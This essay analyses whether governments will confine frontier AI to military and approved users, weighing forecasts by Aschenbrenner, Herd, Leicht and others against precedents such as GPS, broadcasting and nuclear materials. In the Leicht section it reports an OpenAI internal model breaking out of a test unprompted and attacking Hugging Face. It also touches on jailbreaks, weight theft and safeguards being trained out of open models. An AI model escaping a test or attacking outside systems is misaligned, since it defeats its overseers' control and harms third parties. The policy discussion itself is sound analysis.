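# Will advanced AI be confined to military and controlled use? The arguments and the historical record

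## What it means to confine a technology

Governments have kept some technologies for their armed forces and let others be sold to anyone. People now disagree about whether governments will keep the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems for soldiers, spies and approved users, or leave ordinary people and companies free to use them.

For years the question circulated mostly among AI safety researchers and in classified policy discussions. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, it came into public view in early 2026, when the US Department of War clashed with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department objected to a supplier setting such limits. People often discuss these disputes in terms of nationalisation,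 which is state ownership of a company or industry, but The Cairo Review finds that word more confusing than helpful. A state can decide who holds an AI model, who gets access to it and when it goes on sale without owning any of the company that built it. Directing a private company through contracts, rules and pressure is usually called soft nationalisation.

### A scale of control

A technology is confined when only the military, the state or users the state approves may use it, and the restriction lasts. A wartime restriction that the government later lifts is not confinement. Many forms of control are weaker than confinement. The table runs from the strictest form of control to the loosest.

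| Step | Who may build or use the technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive military control | Only armed forces and their contractors | The B-2 stealth bomber, which Northrop Grumman built for the US Air Force alone |
| State monopoly | Only the state, though not necessarily the military, may own or operate it | Plutonium and enriched uranium in the United States after 1946, all of which belonged for years to a civilian federal commission |
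| Licensing | Private parties, once the state has given permission, on conditions it sets | Commercial rockets: a US company needs a federal licence to launch one into orbit |
| Export control | People at home; foreign countries and foreign persons only with permission | High-grade night-vision goggles, which an American can buy in a shop but needs permission to send abroad |
| Ordinary regulation | Anyone, as long as the product meets general standards | Electric kettles, which have to pass safety tests |
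| No special rules | Anyone | Word processors |

These steps describe what the law permits, not price. Few people own a private jet, but no rule reserves jets for the state, so expense alone does not make a technology confined.

Licensing a technology does not always confine it. Cars meet the literal definition of confinement, since every driver holds a licence and is in that sense an approved user, but people don't generally think of cars as confined because any adult who passes the test gets a licence. Licensing would confine cars if officials approved only a few applicants and could withdraw permission whenever they liked. So there is not much to learn from a proposal to "license" advanced AI until its supporters explain who would get a licence.

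Export control fits the scale awkwardly too, because it sorts people by nationality and place. A country can leave a technology unrestricted at home and still forbid its sale abroad. Because the rules cover foreign persons, they can also apply inside the country, for example to a foreign engineer in a domestic laboratory. If a company sells a service online to customers everywhere, a restriction on foreigners may cut off a large part of its business. The United States has already applied export controls to AI. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, an essay from the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that the administration imposed them on a leading AI company in 2026 "with little to no justification".

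### Why a ban is different

Confinement limits who may use a technology, but normally still allows the military to use it. A total ban applies to everyone, including the military, so it does not belong on the scale as a step above exclusive military control. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, is a total ban because the states that joined it undertook never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, with no exemption for their armies. A law that forbids civilians to own machine guns but lets the army keep them is confinement, even if newspapers call it a ban.

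A government gives up little by confining a technology, and may gain an advantage over everyone denied access to it. Accepting a ban is harder, because the government must do without the technology itself and either trust its rivals to do the same or find a way to check. An argument that AI is too dangerous for the public may therefore support confinement without supporting a ban. If AI is too dangerous for anyone, including the military, that counts against both confinement and open sale.

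Both ideas are under discussion inside the AI companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who know of the internal debates at the two firms. Some of those involved want to stop releasing the strongest future models to the public and use them only in-house. Others think the companies should stop training new models altogether. If every developer stopped training, the armed forces would get no new models either, and the result would resemble a ban. To an ordinary customer, keeping models in-house would look much like confinement, but the company, not the state, would decide. The restriction would probably be less durable as a result, because a company can quickly reverse its own policy and has a commercial reason to do so once a competitor sells an equally strong model.

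### Who invents, who operates, who uses

Debates about the future of AI often merge three questions: who invents a technology, who may operate it, and who may use its products. The answers can differ for the same technology. For example, the Department of War records that the US military developed the Global Positioning System (GPS), the satellite network that phone maps rely on. The US Space Force operates the satellites, but anyone in the world with a receiver may use the signal for free. GPS also has a separate military service, which only US and allied armed forces and approved government agencies may use.

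Some familiar inferences look weaker once these questions are separated. GPS shows that a military invention need not stay with the military. The opposite inference, from private invention to public use, is more tempting for AI because private companies lead the field. FitzGerald and Parziale (2017), in *As technology goes democratic, nations lose military control*, observed that governments funded the most consequential breakthroughs of much of the twentieth century and used them for military advantage. They wrote that developers now focus more on hundreds of millions of ordinary users, which leaves governments little scope to influence how people develop or use a technology. Their observation about who invents is sound, but their conclusion about who controls needs further support, because a government can pass laws about things it did not invent. Nine years after the essay, the US government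 put export controls on an AI company that it had neither founded nor bought.

Using AI can mean sending requests to a model or benefiting from something the model has made. In 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Any mathematician can read the proof and build on it, but hardly anyone can query the model. Mills reports that some people want this to become the general pattern, with the strongest models kept inside the leading companies and outsiders getting products based on them in science, mathematics and business. A patient might then take a drug designed by a model that the patient could not query.

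### Models, weights and copies

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly on examples until the model gives useful results, and afterwards they largely determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago may be unremarkable today without having changed. "Confining frontier AI" could therefore mean restricting particular models permanently, or withholding each new model until a stronger one replaces it. Under the second policy, the public would eventually get every model, but never while it was the most capable.

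Compute, the computing power developers need to train and run models, comes mostly from specialised chips and is expensive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 30 governments and international organisations helped guide, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can spend that much, so the number building frontier models has stayed small without the need for a law. The expense also makes compute a possible control point, meaning a scarce input or facility that a technology depends on, whose holder can decide who uses the technology.

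Customers can use a model in two basic ways. In the first, the weights stay on the company's servers, and the customer sends requests over the internet and receives answers, as with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. The company can monitor requests, refuse some of them, fix a fault for all its customers at once and close accounts. In the second, the customer has a copy of the weights and runs the model on a computer of their choice. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

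Bengio and colleagues describe a range of arrangements between complete secrecy and complete openness. Some models can be used only inside the company that developed them. Others are available only through an app. A developer may also let customers connect their own software to a model or adapt it with additional training, without releasing the weights. Some developers make the weights downloadable, and the most open also publish the training data and code and place no limits on use.

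The important dividing line for confinement is whether people can download the model. Until they can, the company can still restrict access, and so can a government that has power over the company. Afterwards, nobody can recall the copies. Websites that host models can delete them, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved the file can still use it, share it and remove the developer's safeguards. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* counts this lack of control as an advantage, since open models make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information and services. Officials who worry about misuse see it as the problem. Some freely available models are also recent and capable. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by Britain's state AI testing institute that the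 best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

So far AI has reached the public on a scale that few technologies have matched so quickly. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Some 200 million of those weekly users arrived within two months, OpenAI's consumer product lead told Kantrowitz in *ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's*. Strong models are also on ordinary sale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the company's president said that people might eventually see it as the start of artificial general intelligence, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported. However, OpenAI planned to give Astra's most powerful cybersecurity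 abilities only to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic offers a single underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users, while organisations that want Mythos for beneficial work in those fields have to apply for it. An arrangement that gives a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to vetted organisations is a trusted-access programme. Both companies also have far more powerful models that they have not released, Mills's sources say. The companies chose these limits themselves, so they are not confinement by the state, although governments have begun to restrict some models too.

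Some people expect governments to reserve the most capable AI for armed forces, intelligence agencies and approved users, and to keep doing so. Others expect it to reach everyone, as radio, electricity and television did. Still others expect a mixture, with most AI in general use and the state controlling access to the most dangerous capabilities. The Cairo Review forecasts a mixture for the United States, in which the leading AI companies stay in private hands and operate more and more like regulated strategic infrastructure.

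## The case that advanced AI will be confined

The argument that governments will confine advanced AI has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will confer decisive military power.
2. States do not leave such power in private hands.
3. States have the means to take it.
4. They will act before it spreads.
5. Control, once taken, can last.

Lasting confinement requires all five premises to be true. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance and treated them as independent would give the conclusion about a one in three chance. That figure is probably too low, because the premises support one another to some extent. A government that expects AI to decide wars, for example, has more reason to move early and keep control. Still, the calculation shows how a person can find every premise plausible and doubt the conclusion. The best-known advocates each argue for some of the premises and assume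 the rest.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Axios summarized them that month in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), cautioning that he invests in AI, so he stands to gain if others share his view of its importance.

His chapter on government control, *IV. The Project*, is about superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. He predicted that such systems would design new weapons, hack computers better than any human, and perhaps run swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could fire them. He thought a lead of a few months might decide a war, and that the whole US arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He therefore compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons rather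 than to the internet.

Aschenbrenner gave several reasons why the US government would not leave a company in charge of superintelligence. Democracies put their armed forces under elected governments, and a chief executive who alone commanded superintelligence might be able to overthrow the state. He was just as worried about theft of the model weights, because he doubted that any private company could hold off Chinese espionage without the vetting, monitoring and guarded sites that only a government can provide. He also expected rival companies to neglect safety in their hurry, and ordinary regulation to be too slow for a situation that would change every week.

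He expected a frightening demonstration of AI's abilities to change the mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027. By 2027 or 2028, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location and a government project would begin. He did not think this required formal nationalisation, since the companies might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Department of Defense much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. By December 2026 the US government had intervened in the release of particular models, but the leading companies were still separate and private.

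Aschenbrenner called his main claim descriptive, a forecast of what the state will do whether or not anyone likes it. But he expected the government to keep only the military uses for itself and to let companies sell civilian ones once the emergency had passed. He compared this to Boeing, which built long-range bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. He also expected open models to keep circulating, a couple of years behind the best. In cyber capabilities, at least, the lag has been only months.

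### The exchange about spaceflight

The forecast that advanced AI will be confined predates today's chatbots. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, an essay hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik (2013) thought it unlikely that powerful militaries would let private AI research go on indefinitely. At some point, he wrote, the US military would confiscate the project from a company such as Google. He allowed for exceptions if AI's abilities jumped too suddenly for anyone to react, or if developers stayed hidden or fled to a country where no one could take them over.

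Tomasik also posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and readers there debated whether governments can build good software. One cited nuclear arsenals and weapons-control systems as proof that governments can build what they really want. Another wondered whether a market would have done better, and suggested comparing government space programmes with private spaceflight. The reply was that companies might well be cheaper, but governments would ban private development of anything as threatening as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, just as they prevent private sales of advanced weapons.

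The person who raised spaceflight was asking who builds things more efficiently. The respondent instead addressed who may build them, and was right that price does not answer that question. But the respondent assumed that a government will treat AI as a weapon and not as a product with some dangerous uses. Rockets are closely related to ballistic missiles, yet private companies launch them under licence, so danger alone does not lead to prohibition.

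Another reader objected that governments might overlook AI until too late, since most were "still in the process of noticing the internet". That objection is much weaker now. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export-control law in June 2026 to make Anthropic cut off its strongest models from foreign nationals. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cited a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release.

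Most of these forecasters also assume that a state convinced of AI's power will want it. Tomasik quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government would try to prevent advanced AI. They agreed it would not, because a foreign power might then build it first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and that states put survival first, but conclude that a race would defeat its own purpose. It would make great-power war, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy more likely.

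Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents states with a trust dilemma, in which each would rather that both held back and races only for fear that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, two governments that fully believed in superintelligence's power might agree to control its development together. An agreement that covered their own armies would be closer to a ban than to confinement. The precedents are discouraging, though. Tomasik also quoted the arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no agreement had ever inhibited a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue.

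### Control without ownership

A prohibition is drastic, and nationalisation is slow and contentious. Herd (2024), in *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), a LessWrong post published soon after Aschenbrenner's essays, argued that a government would need neither. It could control AGI without building it, because the state has a monopoly on force. A couple of armed officials could visit the company and explain that the government wants a part in every consequential decision. Herd thought existing security law would probably be enough, and that legislators would quickly change it if not. A company that fled abroad would face the same pressure from another government. Herd conceded that politicians might miss the importance of AGI, but thought national security officials would not.

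One person replied that the balance of power may have shifted toward technology companies, because they run the channels that voters use to learn about politicians and that officials use to plan. A company could therefore punish its opponents or learn of a takeover in advance. Herd answered that this might protect Google and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which control no media. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2024, because so many voters use ChatGPT.

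Events in 2026 support Herd on the means. In February the US government threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private production in an emergency. Rozenshtein judged the legal authority for the June order plausible, though the facts were murky. Neither step involved taking ownership. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous forecast, also relies on the state's advantage over companies. It estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes through the leader of an AI company account for only about 8 percentage points of that, mainly because the company's own government could see the threat coming and stop it. These numbers are largely gut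 estimates. Most of the remaining risk involves a head of government, so the forecast also gives a reason to fear state control.

Herd showed how a government could get control of a company, but not that it would keep the company's products from the public. By Herd's account, officials would then decide which economic and military uses to allow, and they could let the company keep selling. Governments already direct many decisions of banks and airlines, yet the public can still open accounts and buy tickets.

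### Leicht's lockdown

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie think tank, has explained more fully than Herd why officials would restrict access as well as supervise. He came to this view gradually. In *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*, an early reply to Aschenbrenner, he thought it implausible that the government would respond decisively at the relevant time. In May 2026 he published an essay predicting that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective". Three months later, in *Locked Down*, he treated state intervention as settled and asked how to make the result tolerable.

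Leicht starts from the state's monopoly on violence. The first nation states disarmed warlords and aristocrats, and their successors kept the monopoly by absorbing each powerful new technology, from tanks and missiles to supercomputers. He thinks advanced AI threatens that monopoly from below. He cites an incident in which OpenAI's leading internal model, without instruction, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Developers are now applying the methods they perfected on software to the life sciences, where the same skill could cure a disease or create a pathogen. Abilities also spread, so open models on ordinary computers will eventually pose the dangers that frontier models pose today.

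Leicht's forecast assumes much less about AI than Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner's depends on AI that wins wars, while Leicht's holds if AI makes enough private individuals dangerous. But this smaller danger may call only for something milder than confinement, such as better safeguards or a trusted-access programme for the riskiest abilities.

Leicht mainly argues that every way of offering a model raises a security question that no company can answer with certainty. US officials accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 only after long negotiations over its classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests so that the model refuses them. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the safeguards out, and the protection from classifiers fails too.

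Keeping the weights on the company's servers leaves other security risks. If outside software can send the model requests, a rival may use the answers to train a cheaper imitation, which is known as distillation. If any paying customer can use the model, someone may find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. If it runs in ordinary commercial data centres, someone may steal the weights. The company can reply that distilling a model without detection would take time, or that there will probably be few jailbreaks. Leicht expects such answers, which promise only that harm is unlikely for a while, to satisfy neither an intelligence official nor an alarmed politician.

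He is surely right that companies cannot offer certainty, but governments do not always require it. They tolerate cars, chemistry sets and encrypted phones, all of which can help criminals, because each misuse does limited damage. The case for confining AI therefore depends on how much harm a single failure could do. If one jailbreak could start a pandemic, an official has good reason to reject a company's assurance that its model is probably safe. If it could expose one company's customer records, the usual remedies of repair and prosecution look adequate.

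Leicht also argues that modern states are better placed to control AI than earlier governments were to contain the printing press, which spread chaotically because no political structure was strong enough to prevent it. He treats cryptography as the obvious modern failure, and attributes it to how hard the technology was to pin down. AI, by contrast, depends on big data centres, nervous investors and official goodwill. The government in turn needs the leading companies for its strategic edge and for the stock market, and the companies will accept a good deal of control to stay in the race. The process begins without any law, when officials mention that they would like a part in security decisions and the developers agree, partly for fear of something worse and partly because their own products alarm them. Leicht observes that officials often partly reverse a particular restriction, but some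 of it usually remains. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the same drift, with decisions about who may use these models moving quietly out of open politics.

All this makes state action likely, but it does not show that the state will act in time. In ChinaTalk's August 2026 interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht expected most members of Congress to avoid the subject until after the November elections and feel obliged to act in 2027. That is slow when open models are only months behind in some fields. Aschenbrenner's favourite comparisons are also cases of late action. He recalled that the United States ignored Covid and then shut down within weeks in March 2020, and that the atomic bomb project idled for two years before the government took it seriously. The bomb project could wait because nobody else had a bomb. The Covid measures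 came after the virus had spread, and if the state reacts to AI in the same way, the weights may already be on thousands of private computers.

Leicht argues that control could last because a state with the most advanced AI could use it to keep others from catching up. The state could watch rival developers, speed up its own research to widen the gap, and monitor where advanced chips go and what they do. No earlier technology would have supported this argument. Owning a printing press does not help anyone stop other people from printing, and although states use satellites to look for other countries' missile sites, a satellite does not help design a better one. Leicht concludes that anyone who believes in truly powerful AI has to accept that a lockdown could be stable.

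"Could be stable" is a modest claim, because the state would have to stay ahead, monitor the chips that matter, including those in other countries, and still want control after a change of government. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, asks which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model carry out longer tasks, is a poor candidate, since the writer's own startup built an effective version with a few engineers in a few months. Chips and very large data centres are harder to copy, so whether enforcement can work depends heavily on them.

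### Grogan's rule and its qualifier

Many of these arguments appeal to a historical rule, which Jared James Grogan has stated most boldly. In the abstract of *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Grogan writes that AI is coming under government authority "like every dual-use technology that has altered the calculus of state power". Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military uses. If the rule meant that the state always decides who may use such a technology, it would be strong evidence for confinement.

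Later in the paper Grogan restates the rule with a qualifier, saying that governments have brought every such technology under their authority "in national security applications". This is a much weaker claim, because the state can control the military and intelligence uses of a technology while everyone else uses it freely. Of his own examples, only the nuclear one comes close to confinement. The US government runs classified networks that are physically separate from the internet, while the public uses the internet. Officials tried to control cryptography, but by his account it spread beyond their reach.

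The rule is also hard to test. It covers only technologies that "materially" change state power, so its defender can always say that a technology that escaped confinement did not change it enough. Grogan himself forecasts a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified track that the public cannot see. He even argues that open weights suit governments, since no supplier can withdraw a model that the state already holds, which gives officials a reason to want open models to exist, at least for their own use.

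### Forecasts and demands

Aschenbrenner, Herd and Leicht predict what governments will do. Others argue for what governments ought to do, and their arguments should not be counted as predictions. For example, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for a takeover of the industry in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on the news site Zeteo in October 2026. The column described AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. It also attacked a draft bill from Anthropic under which, in Ackerman's reading, regulators would block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Readers took the column for a bailout proposal. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman explained that the owners should get nothing and named the Defense Production Act as the legal means.

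Ackerman wants to take AI away from its owners, and also objects to the industry embedding itself in the security state. Nationalisation need not mean confinement, since a nationalised company could still serve everyone, as public railways do. Schneier and Sanders (2026) make a similar complaint about ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They write that both companies began as safer alternatives to corporate AI, then gave in to the same market incentives. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) comes much closer to demanding confinement. It calls for the state to secure frontier research against Chinese spying, and cites a congressional commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI.

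Demands for nationalisation can still affect forecasts, because a government is more likely to do what many people are asking for. According to Fortune (2026), Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, claimed that momentum was with those who want to nationalise the leading AI companies. Karp had earlier warned that an industry which threatened white-collar jobs and snubbed the military would bring nationalisation on itself. His argument relies on anger at the industry, whereas Aschenbrenner's relies on AI's decisive military power. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but did not think it very likely on the current path.

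### What kind of evidence each premise needs

The premise that states do not leave decisive power in private hands is a historical claim, which readers can check against what governments did with radio, rockets, nuclear reactors and cryptography. Whether advanced AI will confer such power is a technical question about systems that do not yet exist and the defences that rivals might build. Whether control can last is also mainly a technical question, because it depends on how well a state can track chips and copies of AI systems, although a later government could also choose to give up control.

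The claims that states have the means and will use them in time are about politics. A government's power over a company in its territory comes from its laws, its courts and its willingness to use force. How quickly it acts depends on elections, how badly an incident frightens people, and how much officials fear damaging an industry that supports the stock market. Therefore, even if states had always seized decisive technologies, the other four premises would remain open.

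## The case that advanced AI will reach everyone

People who expect advanced AI to reach everyone also argue from history. They say radio, electricity, television and spaceflight all once seemed too powerful or too strategic for private hands, but eventually reached the public. McGarry (2026), in *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, predicts without hedging that AI will become as ubiquitous in this century as electricity became in the last.

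The prediction that advanced AI will reach everyone has in one sense already come true, given how many people use ChatGPT. The dispute is about the strongest models, for which the precedents are less clear. Electricity spread widely, but no major government had tried to reserve it for its army. A technology can also spread to everyone while its most powerful version does not. Anyone could buy a radio or a television, but running a station required a licence. Private companies launch rockets, but only a few states have nuclear missiles.

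### Thierer and the airwaves

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer writes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for sweeping political control, and that communications technologies attract the most. The reasons given are nearly always safety, security, jobs and a fair share of the wealth. Calls to control AI came after ChatGPT's debut, and again after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate release. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies. Thierer counts equity stakes as "soft" nationalisation, although the term more often means control without ownership.

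Thierer thinks government control would do several kinds of damage. Officials would choose which companies and technical approaches deserved support. That would hurt newcomers, and some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago. Companies would focus on pleasing politicians. Thierer's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set US airline routes and prices until the late 1970s, when the economist Alfred Kahn took charge of it. Kahn found the board so attached to the airlines it regulated that he thought only abolishing it would help passengers. Thierer also fears for free speech, citing Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war.

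These are reasons to oppose government control, but governments often adopt harmful policies anyway. Thierer himself gives a major example when he complains that over the past century the US government owned the airwaves, licensed the stations, and controlled prices, entry and content. The calls to control broadcasting succeeded, which is the only reason Carr can threaten licences today. Even so, nearly every American household had a radio or a television during those years. If AI followed broadcasting, a few approved companies would run the models under pressure from officials. Thierer would strongly dislike that outcome, but AI would not be confined, because everybody would be a customer.

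Brookings' *Happy anniversary Alexander Graham Bell* raises a different problem for arguments that rely on open markets. The internet's openness let start-ups in, but a handful of platforms came to dominate search, social media, mobile operating systems and digital advertising. The same could happen with AI if a few companies control chips and cloud computing. Control by private companies is not state control, but it would leave a government that wanted to restrict AI with only a few companies to deal with.

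The personal computer may be the most hopeful precedent. In the 1960s computers were huge, expensive machines from companies such as IBM, and many people on the left saw them as part of the military-industrial complex. Californian hobbyists wanted small, cheap machines that would give power to individuals, and their movement led to the Apple II. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, retells this history in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), but he acknowledges that while computers shrank, AI improves by using more chips, data and power in ever larger data centres. He argues that legislators and institutions can still choose who may use AI, whatever the size of the machines. He adds that governments have a long record of taking away freedoms in the name of threats, some of them real. There were Soviet spies in the McCarthy years, yet people later concluded that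 the loss of liberty had not been worth it. This is only partly reassuring as a forecast, because the regret came after the restrictions.

### Staff, money and consent

Mythos prompted a more practical argument from Dean Ball, who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he asked whether models this capable should ever be released or should stay under government control. He thought Mythos was both a weapon and the next major advance in software, so a country would win the AI race only if the technology spread quickly through its economy.

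Ball doubted that a state-run project could do the work. Foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies, and a "Manhattan Project" for AI might not be able to employ them. It would also lose access to much of the world's capital, so taxpayers would have to provide hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions, for data centres. Americans already dislike the privately funded ones.

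These are good objections to ownership, but they are much weaker against control without ownership. Two months after the article appeared, the administration restricted Anthropic's strongest models without hiring a researcher or buying a data centre. Ball complained in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that officials had given about 90 minutes' notice. His point about foreign staff holds up best, because a lasting order that covered employees would keep many researchers from their own work. But a government can make exceptions, and the original Manhattan Project relied heavily on refugee physicists.

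Ball also opposed giving one agency the power to license AI, as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He argued that the risks of a technology with so many uses are too varied for one body to understand, and that both the industry and its opponents would press the agency for favours. But an agency could restrict only the strongest models that can find software flaws or help someone make a pathogen, and leave the rest to ordinary law. Ball wrote that AI is different from earlier software, and instead of licensing he proposed disclosure rules, specialised government testing and private auditors who would check companies' safety claims.

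### An ingredient or a weapon

Ball's worry about the breadth of AI's uses belongs to an older argument that AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that improves for a long time and comes to be used across the whole economy. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, called AI "the ultimate enabler" and compared it to the combustion engine and electricity. Unlike a missile, which has one purpose, an algorithm that recognises images can tag holiday photographs, identify products in a shop, or analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a US military programme. Because companies were developing these methods for civilian customers, Horowitz expected military versions to spread quickly, making it hard for any one country to keep an early lead.

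That forecast concerns armies getting AI from one another's industries, so it is little guide to whether the public would get the best of it. Horowitz also limited it to narrow AI, systems that each do one task, such as playing the board game Go. Today's frontier models do many, including writing code, proving theorems and hacking computers. He named two developments that could reverse his conclusion. Military laboratories might make the important advances, which outsiders would find harder to copy, or the computing power might become too expensive for all but the richest companies and countries. Training now costs so much that the second has largely happened at the frontier.

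In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, Maxwell Tabarrok accepted Aschenbrenner's main premises, including that AI will be essential to military competition, but denied that a government takeover follows. He compared AI to electricity. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, and so do the factories that make them, yet private firms developed it and mostly still supply it. Steel, explosives, computing and the internet are similar. The government buys these things, but often isn't the largest customer.

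The early stages of military production can stay open while the last few stay secret. A rival can know all about power stations and jet engines and still not know how to build a B-2 bomber. Tabarrok considered nuclear weapons the exception, because governments oversee an unusually large share of their supply chain.

Tabarrok argued that whether AI resembles electricity or the bomb depends on how much work remains after a company has trained a model. He cited evidence from Aschenbrenner's own essays that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about 2 per cent of a set of real programming tasks by itself and 14 to 23 per cent with additional software built around it. If so much of the value comes from what people add, an army can buy an ordinary model and combine it with secret data and tools while the model stays on public sale. Project Maven gives this some support. Ball credits it with cutting missile-targeting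 teams from 2,000 people to 20, and much of the data such teams need is already secret.

Mythos fits the theory less well. Ball thought its abilities were about what one would expect given its size and computing power, which suggests that general improvement had made it skilled at hacking without any secret final step. Tabarrok accepted the implication that if AGI turns out to be a single system that can do any task on command, governments will fight hard to lock everyone else out.

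The way Anthropic sells its models shows a flaw in the comparison with a bomber. The secret work on a bomber comes late and makes the product dangerous, whereas the late work on Fable consists of safeguards that make a dangerous model safer to sell. A state that fears the dangerous version therefore has to protect the underlying model, the stage that Tabarrok thought could remain open. The public can still use Fable on the company's servers, but officials have a reason to object if anyone wants to publish the weights.

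### Wide use as protection

Ball, who had accepted a job at OpenAI by the time of the interview, also argued against restricting access because he sees society as a system for processing information, in which millions of people work out at once how to handle each new ability. If AI policy is made in secret, he argued, that work falls to a small group. He guessed that about 20 people were improvising US policy and that 15 of them knew little about AI. He especially disliked a voluntary testing programme, with classified details, under which intelligence agencies could examine models for 30 days before release. The public might not know that a model existed, let alone why officials had restricted it.

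Ball also hopes that wide use will protect access to AI, because every bank, university and manufacturer that relies on it gains a reason to resist a government seizure. "I want all the capitalists on the side of AI," he said. He conceded that the state could use the Defense Production Act to commandeer computing power, and that his own Action Plan alludes to the armed forces taking over the country's data centres in a crisis. He doubts that the state will do either, because it and the AI companies need each other.

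The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the point about dependence further in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He argues that once a company's AI is part of everything the Pentagon's suppliers make, most technology companies would give up their Pentagon contracts, which bring in a tiny share of their revenue, if told to stop using that AI. The Pentagon gave its suppliers such an order after its quarrel with Anthropic. But Patel also thinks no military should let a private supplier hold a kill switch over its operations. Dependence on AI therefore makes it harder for a military to restrict, but also gives the military a stronger reason to control the companies that provide it.

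Ordinary businesses may not yet depend on the strongest models enough to press for access to them. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, a column from November 2026, contrasts OpenAI's manuscripts on 377 previously unresolved mathematical questions with a bank's chatbot that still can't sort out a transfer of funds. Few companies can yet use everything the best models offer, so developers lose little by withholding them. The column does predict that rivals will copy a leading developer's methods or hire its staff, probably within a month or two, which is a reason to doubt that any one developer will keep its lead. That would spread the strongest AI among developers, but they could all still keep their best models in-house.

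### Slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, treat slow adoption as central. They accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They would ask how to speed up the trials, whereas others ignore the delay or treat it as a reason to dismiss AI's promise.

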